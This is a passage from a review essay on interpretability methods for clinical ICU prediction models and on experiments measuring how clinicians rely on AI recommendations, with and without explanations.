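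Most other researchers test an explanation by removing the inputs with the highest scores, say the top 10%, and measuring how far the prediction moves. If it moves much further than it does after removing 10% at random, the method has found inputs that matter to the model. They can also keep only the top inputs and check whether the prediction stays about the same.

Removing the most important values from a record may make it unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the prediction. Remove-and-retrain avoids this problem by blanking the top-ranked inputs in both the training and test data, training a new model, and measuring how much accuracy drops.

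Removing the top-ranked inputs and retraining produces a different model from the one being explained, so this test can make a faithful explanation look wrong. Suppose the original model relied on creatinine and ignored urea nitrogen, which carries the same information. An explanation that ranks creatinine first is faithful, but it will appear to have failed because the retrained model will use urea nitrogen instead and predict just as well. Retraining shows which inputs hold information about the outcome that is not available elsewhere in the record.

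### A benchmark on Boston mortality models

Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) used remove-and-retrain to compare 11 attribution methods in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*. They trained five networks to predict death in the hospital from the first 24 hours of 43,005 ICU stays, with AUCs between 0.90 and 0.96. For each method, they replaced the 10% of inputs it ranked most important with average values, retrained the networks, and continued in steps of 10% until no inputs were left. The table gives roughly the average AUC over these steps for four of the networks. A lower number means a better explanation, because removing the inputs that matter most should reduce the AUC fastest.

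| Order of removal | LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer | LSTM with built-in attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.915 |
| Plain gradient | 0.898 | 0.893 | 0.909 | 0.884 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.863 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.910 | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| Attention | – | – | – | 0.892 |
| Deleting one input at a time | 0.811 | 0.824 | 0.792 | 0.830 |
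| ArchDetect | 0.774 | 0.818 | 0.784 | 0.805 |

ArchDetect did best on all five networks. It inserts one input into a blank record, rather than deleting one, and measures how much the prediction changes relative to the size of the input. Gradients did little better than random on the convolutional network.

Sampled Shapley values ranked inputs about as well as a random order, or worse, on every network. The sampling may be at fault rather than the formula, because the method tries only some of the possible orders for adding inputs, and with 3,936 inputs per patient the result may be mostly noise. Hospitals would be using an approximation too, though. A method's family does not predict how well it will do either, since a second deletion method, which blanks out blocks of neighbouring inputs, also scored close to random.

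These methods explained the same predictions by the same networks. One ranking makes the LSTM's average AUC fall to 0.774 and another leaves it at 0.910, so the two must differ a great deal in which inputs they place first. A doctor who sees only one ranking has no way of knowing that the other differs.

The random row also shows that much of the ICU record is redundant. The LSTM's AUC was 0.938 with all its inputs, and it still averaged 0.909 as the researchers removed inputs in random order and retrained it. Because a retrained network can predict almost as well from the remaining inputs, remove-and-retrain is a weak guide to which inputs the original network used.

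Attention beat the random order but did worse than integrated gradients and much worse than ArchDetect. Meng and colleagues point to similar findings in language processing, where attention weights largely fail to match other measures of a word's importance. One possible objection is that the test judges the weights by what a different network can do without those inputs. Attention weights are also part of the original calculation, unlike the scores from an outside method. But they describe how the network combined its internal states, and clinicians want to know about the measurements.

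Meng and colleagues found that, for any two networks, at least two thirds of the inputs on their combined top-50 lists appeared on both. They considered this consistency somewhat reassuring, arguing that a correct method should produce it because the true set of important inputs is unique. There may be a single set of inputs that matter to patients' survival, but networks can differ in which inputs they rely on, and a faithful method would have to show those differences.

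The benchmark's most useful result may be a warning about fairness. ArchDetect ranked demographic features among the important inputs, which led the researchers to audit the networks. They found that the networks often relied on race to different degrees in different groups of patients. An explanation that prompts an audit doesn't have to be perfectly faithful, because the audit can check it.

### Reading the concepts inside a network

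Attribution methods score inputs, but a network might combine inputs into a concept like "kidney failure" before making a prediction. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to find such concepts in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. Inside one of their networks, each measurement becomes a list of 128 numbers, and no single number stands for shock or kidney failure. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few patterns from a learned dictionary, and hoped that people could understand each pattern separately.

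The procedure had six steps:

1. The researchers froze the trained network, ran patients through it, and arranged its internal lists in a grid with a cell for each variable in each of 48 hours.
2. For each of 1,280 dictionary entries, the autoencoder calculated how active the entry was in each hour, using at most five variables.
3. It gave each entry four time windows. For each patient, it kept only 128 of the 5,120 windows and set the rest to zero, which is what makes it sparse.
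4. It rebuilt the original lists from what was left, now with at most three variables per entry. Training adjusted the dictionary to make the rebuilt lists resemble the originals.
5. Another small network learned which windows to emphasize, out of those available for each patient, to reproduce the original prediction.
6. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the common entries after reading their main variables and up to 20 example episodes.

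Leaving out a constant, step 4 rebuilds the list for variable $v$ at hour $t$ as

$$\hat{h}_{t,v} = \sum_k a_{k,t}\, w_{k,v}\, p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the pattern for entry $k$, $a_{k,t}$ is its activity in that hour and $w_{k,v}$ is its weight on the variable. Suppose a kidney entry has an activity of 2 at hour 20, a weight of 0.5 on creatinine and none on heart rate. It adds one copy of its pattern to creatinine's list for that hour and leaves heart rate's list alone.

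One real entry combined creatinine, urea nitrogen and urine output, and the language model named it "acute kidney injury with oliguria" (low urine output). Patients in whom it was active had about five times the odds of dying.

Unlike deletion tests, such a dictionary could let a developer read through the 479 entries that were active in more than 1% of patients and notice one that reflects a local habit, much as the pneumonia researchers came across the asthma rule. This would serve Lipton's aim of transferability, and the entries might also suggest causes for scientists to test.

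### Faithful on four networks out of five

Yeo and colleagues tested the autoencoder on five types of network, two versions of the Boston database and three outcomes: death in the hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than a week. They removed the top-ranked inputs without retraining and measured how much the predictions changed, so a higher score is better here. They repeated the test with three definitions of an "absent" input. Each cell gives the autoencoder's score, followed by the best score from a rival method.

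| Network | Replaced by the patient's nearest reading | Replaced by the median | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.086 / 0.063 | 0.092 / 0.100 | 0.197 / 0.191 |
| Transformer with pretraining | 0.076 / 0.054 | 0.071 / 0.086 | 0.071 / 0.069 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 / 0.062 | 0.099 / 0.098 | 0.118 / 0.143 |
| BAT | 0.043 / 0.037 | 0.038 / 0.071 | 0.074 / 0.100 |
| STraTS | 0.016 / 0.071 | 0.015 / 0.106 | 0.067 / 0.252 |

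The autoencoder was the most faithful method on four of the five networks when removed readings were replaced with the nearest reading, which the researchers consider the most realistic choice. It was the most faithful on two networks when the readings were deleted, and on one when they were replaced with the median. The result therefore depends heavily on how readings are removed.

On STraTS, the autoencoder failed whichever replacement the researchers used. The gap may be even larger than the first column suggests, because the paper's summary lists 0.034 for a learned-mask method on this network, but its results for the separate outcomes average about 0.09. The researchers blame the design of STraTS, which averages each layer's output with its input and so blurs the differences between variables. When they replaced this step and repeated the test for predicting death on the older database,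 the autoencoder's score rose from 0.015 to 0.044, close to the best rival's 0.050, but a hospital that buys a finished model can't make this change.

Yeo and colleagues also measured plausibility, by checking whether a method gave its highest scores to readings that are abnormal under SOFA. A method could score perfectly on this test by copying SOFA and ignoring the network. On two of the five networks, the method that was most plausible by one measure changed the predictions less than half as much as the most faithful method did.

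Some of the researchers' choices favoured plausibility over faithfulness. For predicting death on the older database, reading one layer of the pretrained transformer gave a faithfulness score of 0.216 and reading another gave 0.091. They chose the second because explanations from the first matched SOFA hardly better than chance on several tasks. They also trained the dictionary to keep each entry within one organ system. Without this constraint, faithfulness rose from 0.149 to 0.184, but the share of entries with at least two variables from the same system fell from 92% to 37%. The concepts are tidy partly because of these choices. If the messier explanations were closer to what the network computed, it would be useful to know what was odd about them.

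Four clinicians with at least ten years of experience rated 30 of the concept labels, and their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. They saw the same variables and example patients as the language model that wrote the labels. Their ratings show that the labels mostly fit that evidence, but not that the network uses the concepts as the labels suggest. Switching concepts off gives better evidence that it does. Switching off the 26 highest-ranked concepts changed the predicted probability by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.10 when 26 of the selected concepts were switched off in random order.

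A label can also omit information that an auditor needs. The entry named "severe metabolic acidosis" gave weight to two measures of blood acidity, but also to a type of insulin, which the label doesn't mention. The researchers suspect that the entry reflects diabetic patients in the data.

The dictionary changes somewhat with each training run. When the researchers repeated the whole process from different random starting points, 77% of the matched entries shared at least two of their three main variables. The rankings of which entries mattered most agreed much less closely, though far better than chance. Two hospitals that apply the same method to the same network could therefore give their doctors different explanations for its predictions.

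### Explanations written by a language model

Doctors are unlikely to read a dictionary of 1,280 entries at the bedside, so Yeo and colleagues asked Claude to turn the results into short paragraphs. For each of 50 patients, Claude wrote one explanation from the top five concepts and their labels, and another from the inputs that a rival method ranked highest. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, judged which explanation was better at identifying clinical concepts instead of listing abnormal values. The four clinicians also judged the comparison in which the rival method was integrated gradients.

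| Condition | Judge | Autoencoder preferred | Integrated gradients preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With concept labels | Clinicians' majority | 39 | 4 | 7 |
| With concept labels | GPT-4o | 33 | 15 | 2 |
| Concept labels removed | GPT-4o | 24 | 23 | 3 |
| Rival's inputs first grouped and summarized by Claude | GPT-4o | 11 | 39 | 0 |

Without the labels, the autoencoder had no clear advantage. When Claude first sorted the rival method's inputs into its own concepts, the rival did much better. Most of the difference between the explanations therefore came from words a language model supplied. The researchers reply that only a shared dictionary can ground such labels in evidence from many patients. That is fair, but the readers were not judging that evidence.

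The judges also compared how faithfully the paragraphs conveyed the analysis Claude had received, and the clinicians called 42 of the 50 pairs a tie. A paragraph could count as faithful even if the attribution it described had nothing to do with the network's calculation.

One patient had a predicted risk of death of 64.6%. The paragraph based on attention weights began with a low temperature at hour 47, then described a high share of one type of white blood cell, which it linked to severe stress or infection. The paragraph based on the autoencoder began with a low temperature early in the stay, then described kidney injury with acidic blood, and did not mention white cells. Each presented its findings as what drove the prediction, and either could pass for a note by a competent doctor.

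Claude had the patient's full table of measurements in both cases, with an instruction to rely only on the analysis. It has enough medical knowledge to build a convincing case for high risk from that table alone. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can produce fluent explanations from any source, and that a good explanation may not reflect how the network reached its prediction. They did not measure how often this happens.

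Lipton distinguishes several kinds of trust, and such text is most likely to produce the ease that comes from a familiar style of reasoning. It could also point out findings that a doctor had overlooked, but a language model could do that without a mortality model. To find out how much the mortality model contributes, researchers could give Claude a list of randomly chosen inputs and see whether clinicians rate the resulting paragraphs lower.

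## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Researchers have tested two ideas about explanations on practicing clinicians, including more than 100 intensive care doctors. The first, voiced by Lipton's imaginary researcher, is that doctors would never accept a diagnosis just because a neural network had produced it. The second, which people who develop explanation methods often hope is true, is that a doctor who sees a model's reasons will notice when the model is wrong.

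### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behavior. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but to measure reliance they compare a clinician's answers before and after seeing the model's advice. A doctor may say she distrusts a system and still let it change her prescription.

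Neither shows whether the doctor was right to follow the advice. Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following bad advice, and under-reliance is rejecting good advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who accept everything an accurate system suggests may perform well even though they are only complying.

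A doctor who catches all of a model's errors can still do worse than one who always follows it. Suppose a model is right in 90 cases out of 100. A doctor who always follows it also gets 90 right. Another doctor corrects all ten errors but replaces 15 right answers with wrong ones, and ends up with 85. An explanation could therefore do harm by making doctors more suspicious of all the model's predictions, or by making them more compliant.

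### Eighty-six doctors and the AI Clinician

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied how 86 ICU doctors responded to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Several of the researchers had helped build the system.

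The AI Clinician learned from the records of 17,083 patients in the Boston database. Its developers cut each stay into four-hour blocks and used a clustering algorithm to sort the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients, called states. They also divided the possible treatments into 25 combinations, five levels of fluid by five levels of vasopressor. Reinforcement learning, a method for finding the actions that earn the most reward over time, then gave every combination a value in every state. The system recommends the combination with the highest value:

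$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a} Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ estimates the future reward, which depends on survival, when a patient in state $s$ receives treatment $a$.

Unlike nearly all the models described so far, the AI Clinician recommends a treatment rather than predicting an outcome. Its advice is harder to check than a mortality model's predictions, which can be compared with who died, because nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient with sepsis. The developers had to estimate from old records how patients would have fared on doses that their doctors often did not give. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) note in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* that critics blame biases in such estimates for recommendations that differ from what bedside clinicians think best.

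Each doctor in the experiment worked through 16 cases on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose a dose of each drug for the next hour. The cases came from real records, laid out much as British ICU doctors usually see them. Every doctor worked under all four conditions, with different patients in each. In the first, the doctor saw only the patient's data. The second added a chart of the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients. The third added the AI Clinician's recommended doses, and the fourth added those doses with an explanation.

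Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions. The table shows how far the prescribed doses were, on average, from those chosen by doctors who saw only the patient's data.

| What the doctor saw besides the patient's data | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (mcg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
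| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts were statistically significant for both AI conditions but not for the other doctors' doses. Explaining the advice made no substantial difference to the shifts, and doctors took about 80 seconds per case in every condition.

The 90 ml figure probably overstates how much the recommendation changed doctors' decisions. The measure counts a difference in either direction as positive, so two groups of doctors would differ somewhat even if the advice had no effect. This bias affects the comparison between 90 and 85 ml less, because it inflates both numbers.

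These doctors followed advice even when it was unexplained, despite having little enthusiasm for the system. When asked afterwards how likely they were to use such a tool, on a scale from 1 to 5, senior doctors averaged 2.16 and those in training 2.55. They rated the usefulness of the explanations at 1.97 and 2.22. Doctors' ratings of the explanations did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice, and their attitudes to AI before the experiment did not predict it either. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that researchers should be wary of judging explanations by asking clinicians whether they were useful.

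The advice also made doctors' prescriptions more alike when the recommended dose was lower than they would otherwise have given, but more varied when it was higher. A hospital that bought such a system to standardize care might see care vary more for some patients.

### What the explanation explained

The null result is partly specific to the one rather weak explanation tested. The AI Clinician assigns a new patient to the state whose average measurements are closest to the patient's. The researchers ranked the patient's measurements by how close each was to that state's average and showed doctors the top five.

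Such a list explains why the system put the patient in that state, but not why patients in that state should get a particular dose. If a patient's temperature exactly matches the group's average, temperature may head the list even if it has no bearing on the fluid recommendation. Some participants commented that the variables did not seem physiologically plausible, and they may have been right to ignore them.

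Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that this was a basic form of explanation and offer other reasons why it had no effect. The recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone who could be persuaded, or doctors making one demanding decision after another may have formed an early habit of using or skipping the explanations. The system also gave a single dose without a range or measure of certainty, which might have mattered more to doctors than an explanation. The participants were volunteers recruited for convenience, and doctors reviewing a case on a screen cannot watch how a patient responds to treatment.

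The experiment also recorded only the final doses, so it can't show how the doctors reached them. Sivaraman and colleagues had 24 ICU clinicians think aloud while using an interface built on the same AI Clinician. Explanations made the clinicians find the system more useful and feel more confident in their own decisions, but did not change how often they agreed with it. These results are consistent with those of the earlier experiment, which had a different design.

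The recordings showed differences between clinicians that a count of agreements would miss. Some clinicians ignored the system throughout, some accepted part of its advice every time, and some accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. Others followed one part of a recommendation while adjusting or delaying another.

A doctor who negotiates with the system by accepting only part of its advice can end up with a treatment that neither would have chosen alone. The AI Clinician assigns a value to each pair of doses, not to each drug separately. If it recommends plenty of fluid with a low dose of vasopressor, a doctor who distrusts the fluid advice but accepts the vasopressor dose will give little of either, and the system may have rated that pair badly. An explanation of the pair as a whole might prevent this, but a list of five typical measurements would not.

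### Safe and unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, studied whether doctors catch bad advice, which they made up so that they could be fairly confident it was bad. They put 38 ICU doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system, and chose again.

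Four of the six recommendations were safe. The other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. Specialists who did not take part had checked that the cases were credible. The doctors were told that the system had done well on past records but had never been tested on current patients.

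Doctors changed at least one dose in 105 of the 228 trials, or 46%. The researchers also asked doctors whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation automatically. Doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure includes cases where doctors asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead of stopping the recommendation.

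These doctors could clearly tell extreme advice from ordinary advice, but they also stopped many safe recommendations. The percentages correspond to about 63 unsafe and 44 safe recommendations stopped, so roughly two in five of those stopped were safe. About 13 unsafe ones would have gone ahead unless a senior colleague stepped in. Some objections to safe advice may have been reasonable, because doctors given identical information had chosen widely different doses before seeing any advice.

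Rejecting a recommendation did not always mean escaping its influence. Festor and colleagues measured influence as the share of the distance to the advice that a doctor moved:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose} - \text{initial dose}}$$

A doctor who planned 100 ml an hour, saw a recommendation of 300 and settled on 150 would score 0.25, having moved a quarter of the way to the recommendation. The score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, but the same score means a larger change in dose when the recommendation is more extreme. On average, vasopressor doses shifted by 0.08 mcg per kg per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses shifted more after safe advice, by 80 ml an hour compared with 40 after unsafe advice.

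Doctors wanted a second opinion in 57% of trials after unsafe advice, compared with 36% after safe advice. Junior doctors asked for one far more often than senior doctors. In one unsafe case per doctor, a nurse tried up to three times to persuade the doctor not to stop the recommendation. Only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and allowed an unsafe dose they had previously decided to stop.

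### Where the doctors looked

The simulated system displayed four kinds of explanation next to every recommendation: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential past cases. If doctors used these explanations to detect bad advice, they should have studied them more closely when the advice was unsafe.

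Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, checked this using glasses that recorded where the doctors looked. The equipment worked for 19 of the 38 doctors. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones, and most of the extra looks went to the recommendation. They looked at each explanation about 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

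That is still a rise of about a quarter, and the researchers say their sample was too small to rule out a real effect, so the finding does not show that doctors ignored the explanations. It is consistent with another result from the full experiment: doctors did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice. They seem to have recognized a dangerous dose by comparing it with what they already intended to give, without investigating how the system had arrived at it.

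The doctors in this study liked the explanations, rating them 3.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 4. But doctors who rated an explanation as more useful did not look at it more. Past cases got the lowest rating, 1.4, which is consistent with the Toronto clinicians' lack of interest in similar patients during an emergency.

Neither simulation paper can show what the explanations contributed to the 83%, because no doctor saw the advice without them. The figure is probably higher than it would be in real practice. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, and Festor and colleagues warn that this could exaggerate how often doctors would stop bad advice. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, and the doctors had no time pressure or other patients.

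In a real ICU, unsafe advice would presumably be rarer than in the simulation. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about eight of the unsafe ones and 287 of the safe ones. Few hospitals would keep a system if staff blocked so much safe advice to catch so few unsafe recommendations. If doctors instead became less cautious after months of good advice, they would stop fewer safe recommendations but might also miss more unsafe ones.

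### Automation bias and a biased model

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer and ignore, or not look for, evidence against it. It appears stronger when people can't easily see the right answer for themselves. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. The ICU doctors did far better with extreme doses of drugs they prescribe every week.

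In a randomized trial outside intensive care, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice subtler errors in AI predictions. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of the participants saw AI predictions with explanations, and half saw predictions alone.

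Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) compares clinicians' diagnostic accuracy with and without predictions from AI models, some of which were sound and others deliberately and systematically biased. Predictions from the sound models, shown with explanations, raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points above what clinicians achieved alone. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

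University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who asked what the highlighted area had to do with pneumonia could have caught the error. Clinicians still followed the model even though the explanations revealed its fault, which is a serious problem for the hope that faithful explanations will protect patients.

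Jabbour's trial does not refute Cinà and colleagues' argument that doctors can judge explanations of health records more easily than explanations of scans. Its explanations highlighted parts of images, so clinicians may have had trouble telling what the model was responding to. A similar trial with biased models of ICU records would test the argument more fairly. It would need to include both a bias that sounds medically reasonable and one that sounds absurd, since doctors are more likely to notice the absurd one.

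### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians' own statements are much more favorable to explanations. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 people who worked mostly in intensive care and emergency medicine at Emory Healthcare. All rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding an AI system's outputs increases their trust. The same share thought that relying too much on AI puts patients at risk, and only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

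Three quarters of the surveyed clinicians would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on an ordinary ward, but only 44% would for a critically ill patient in the ICU. The interviews suggest that clinicians think the sickest patients need more human judgment. But the survey asked about hypothetical situations, and the doctors in Nagendran's study, who were also skeptical, still changed their doses for ICU patients.

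It is not always clear what people in such surveys mean by understanding. Darla and colleagues also interviewed 11 clinicians and showed them mock alerts that suggested switching from one kind of intravenous fluid to another. Seven preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the study behind the suggestion. The study could explain why the treatment might work, but not how a model picked out this patient. Eight of the 11 preferred an alert that did not mention AI. The mock alerts differed in several ways at once, so these preferences are only suggestive. Several of the researchers were also involved in the trial that the alerts came from.

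In Toronto, Tonekaboni and colleagues found that clinicians wanted explanations largely to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. None of the dosing experiments measured whether explanations help with this. A faithful explanation could help a doctor defend a prescription at a handover even if it didn't change the prescription. One junior doctor said of a score without an explanation that "you can still use it" but that it would carry less weight than one whose meaning was clear, although the dosing experiment found no such difference.

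The Toronto clinicians also said they would keep using a tool if it repeatedly proved right about their own patients. Experience with a model seems a reasonable way to learn how often it raises false alarms, but it is poorly suited to finding rare, serious faults. A doctor could use a model with the asthma error for months without seeing a patient who exposed it.

### When two explanations disagree

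Different methods often give different reasons for the same prediction, which might alarm hospital staff. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian ICUs about this. They showed the clinicians a prototype tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead, along with the three main factors behind a warning as calculated by each of two methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, but none of the second method's factors matched it. For another patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

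The clinicians were not very concerned, as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient either way. One senior nurse said she would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", because it was up to staff to work out what was wrong. A senior doctor could think of many cases in which different evidence led to the same conclusion. Several participants said that explanations would matter most to junior staff, with complex patients, and when a tool was new. Rahman and colleagues conclude that people need explanations less as they gain experience of a tool's performance.

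This gives some support to those who put tested accuracy first, and it makes sense for an alarm that only sends someone to the bedside. But the researchers chose cases in which the prediction had been correct, and clinicians on the ward have to act before they know whether a prediction is correct. If conflicting explanations are a sign that a prediction is unreliable, ignoring the conflict could be a mistake. The researchers recommend studying cases in which the tool's prediction conflicts with what clinicians expect.

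Twelve of the 14 participants also said or implied that they trust a tool when its output matches their own thinking. One doctor preferred an explanation because it fitted what he already believed about the patient. People who choose explanations this way are judging them by how plausible they seem rather than by how faithfully they describe how the model works.

Developers can't reliably guess what clinicians will find convincing. In *What is Interpretable?*, an early experiment, Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018) showed 14 doctors different kinds of evidence about a neural network that predicted deaths from heart failure. They also asked 30 machine learning experts to predict how confident the doctors would feel. The experts expected the doctors to respond strongly to seeing whether each patient had survived, but the doctors responded more to a tool that let them change a patient's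 details and watch the risk change. The doctors were less confident when they saw all the evidence than when they saw some smaller selections of it. The samples were too small for firm conclusions, and confidence, again, is not a measure of how well the doctors used the predictions.

### Experiments that favor explanations

Some recent trials find that explanations change clinicians' behavior. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who decided on blood products for patients before surgery. They accepted advice more when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with only SHAP, a popular way of approximating Shapley values. Senior faculty moved 34% of the way towards the advice when it came alone, 57% when it came with SHAP scores, and 73% when it came with both the scores and a clinical interpretation.

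These large differences suggest that putting the reasons into clinical language matters, and that the explanation in the AI Clinician experiment may have failed partly because it was so basic. But this experiment measured how far doctors accepted the advice, and an explanation that makes good advice more persuasive may do the same for bad advice. To test whether the explanations improved doctors' judgment, researchers would need to include wrong recommendations and see whether the explanations made doctors reject more of them.

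A 2026 dermatology study came closer to measuring judgment. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and Columbia compared AI predictions alone with predictions shown with similar images, heat maps or explanations written by a language model. According to Digital Health Insights, the written explanations did not necessarily make physicians more accurate, but did make their confidence better match whether they were right.

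Knowing when she may be wrong could help a doctor in intensive care, because she can then order another test or call a colleague, as the doctors in the simulated ward did. She also has to know enough to evaluate the explanation. The result comes from images of skin, which a physician can look at again while reading the text, and it may not carry over to a forecast built from two days of hourly readings.

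Nicolson and colleagues measured appropriate reliance directly. Nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the image with examples from training. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate. It fell to 14.3 days with explanations, but this further improvement could easily have been chance. Appropriate reliance on the model rose from 66% to 69% of cases, which was also not a significant change.

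Individual results varied widely around the averages. Some participants did better with explanations and others did worse, and nothing the researchers knew in advance, such as age or experience, predicted which. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped had generally improved. This conflicts with the finding that ICU doctors' ratings did not match their behavior, but with only ten participants, it is hard to say how much weight this result deserves.

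The main problem in the ultrasound study was that participants relied on the model too little. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better on average by copying it. Even with explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites similar findings from controlled studies of systems that give a second opinion. Doctors who ignore a good model also harm patients, though critics of black boxes worry mostly about doctors who trust a model too much.

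### Making advice easier to check

The mixed results may reflect differences in how much work an explanation saves. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* describes research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer take less effort than accepting it blindly. Otherwise, people tend to rely on rules of thumb, such as trusting the system simply because it gives reasons.

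Suppose a model predicts a high risk of death and its explanation attributes most of the increase to a single lactate of 9. A nurse who knows the sample was contaminated can dismiss the prediction within seconds. An explanation that lists age, heart rate, creatinine, temperature and sodium gives her nothing as specific to check. She would have to reassess the whole patient, which she could do without the explanation. The AI Clinician's five typical measurements were of this second kind.

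Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, question whether accepting or rejecting advice is the right thing to study. They observed six ICU teams and then had 25 physicians think aloud about complex sepsis cases while using several prototype tools. The tools offered eight kinds of information, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done for similar patients, and the risk of needing a second drug under the plan the physician selected. Some kinds of information helped physicians resolve a contradiction in the data, and others led them to consider an alternative or to prefer a particular plan.

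On this view, an explanation can be useful even to a doctor who rejects the recommendation, because it may help her notice something she had missed. The physicians valued information that added to what they knew and was relevant to the decision they were facing. That standard is hard for a mortality model to meet. Sivaraman and colleagues observe that conventional tools tend to be most accurate in straightforward cases, where experienced doctors need little help, and less useful in complicated cases, where doctors want help.

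## What each position asks of a hospital and its regulators

Hospitals have to decide whether to use particular models before researchers settle what clinicians need from them. Suppose a company offers a deep learning alert for deterioration to a hospital that admits 2,000 patients a year to its 24-bed ICU. Every hour, the network uses each patient's vital signs, laboratory results and drug orders, along with the time of each entry, to estimate the chance that the patient will die, or will need resuscitation or an emergency breathing tube, within 12 hours. If the estimate exceeds 20%, a nurse gets a phone message listing the three inputs that an attribution method scored highest. The company reports an AUC of 0.88 at other hospitals.

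People who disagree about interpretability would ask this hospital for different things. The 25% limit in the table is invented, like the rest of the case.

| Demand | Before switching the alert on | Afterwards | Reason to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transparent model | A scorecard that clinicians have read line by line, or proof that the network finds clearly more patients | Reread the card after each retraining; compare it with the network every year | Clinicians find a harmful pattern and nobody can correct it |
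| A stated purpose for any explanation | A written statement of who will use the three inputs and for what; a test that includes false alerts | How often staff dismiss true alerts and false ones | The list fails its purpose, and staff can't use the alert safely without it |
| Local validation | A silent run on the hospital's own patients, with targets agreed in advance | Share of flagged patients who deteriorate, share of deteriorations missed, calibration, alerts per shift | Fewer than 25% of flagged patients deteriorate over three months |
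| Tests for reliance on care patterns | Accuracy on data from before staff reacted; predictions after deleting staff orders | Repeat both tests whenever staff change how they test or chart | Most alerts come after staff have acted, or disappear without the orders |

### Three months of silent predictions

Suppose the network runs for three months while staff cannot see its predictions. Of 500 patients, 50 deteriorate. The network flags 100 patients, including 35 of those 50.

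Finding 35 of 50 is a rate of 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. A full year at the same rate would narrow the range to between 63% and 76%. But if the alert works, patients would go without it for that year.

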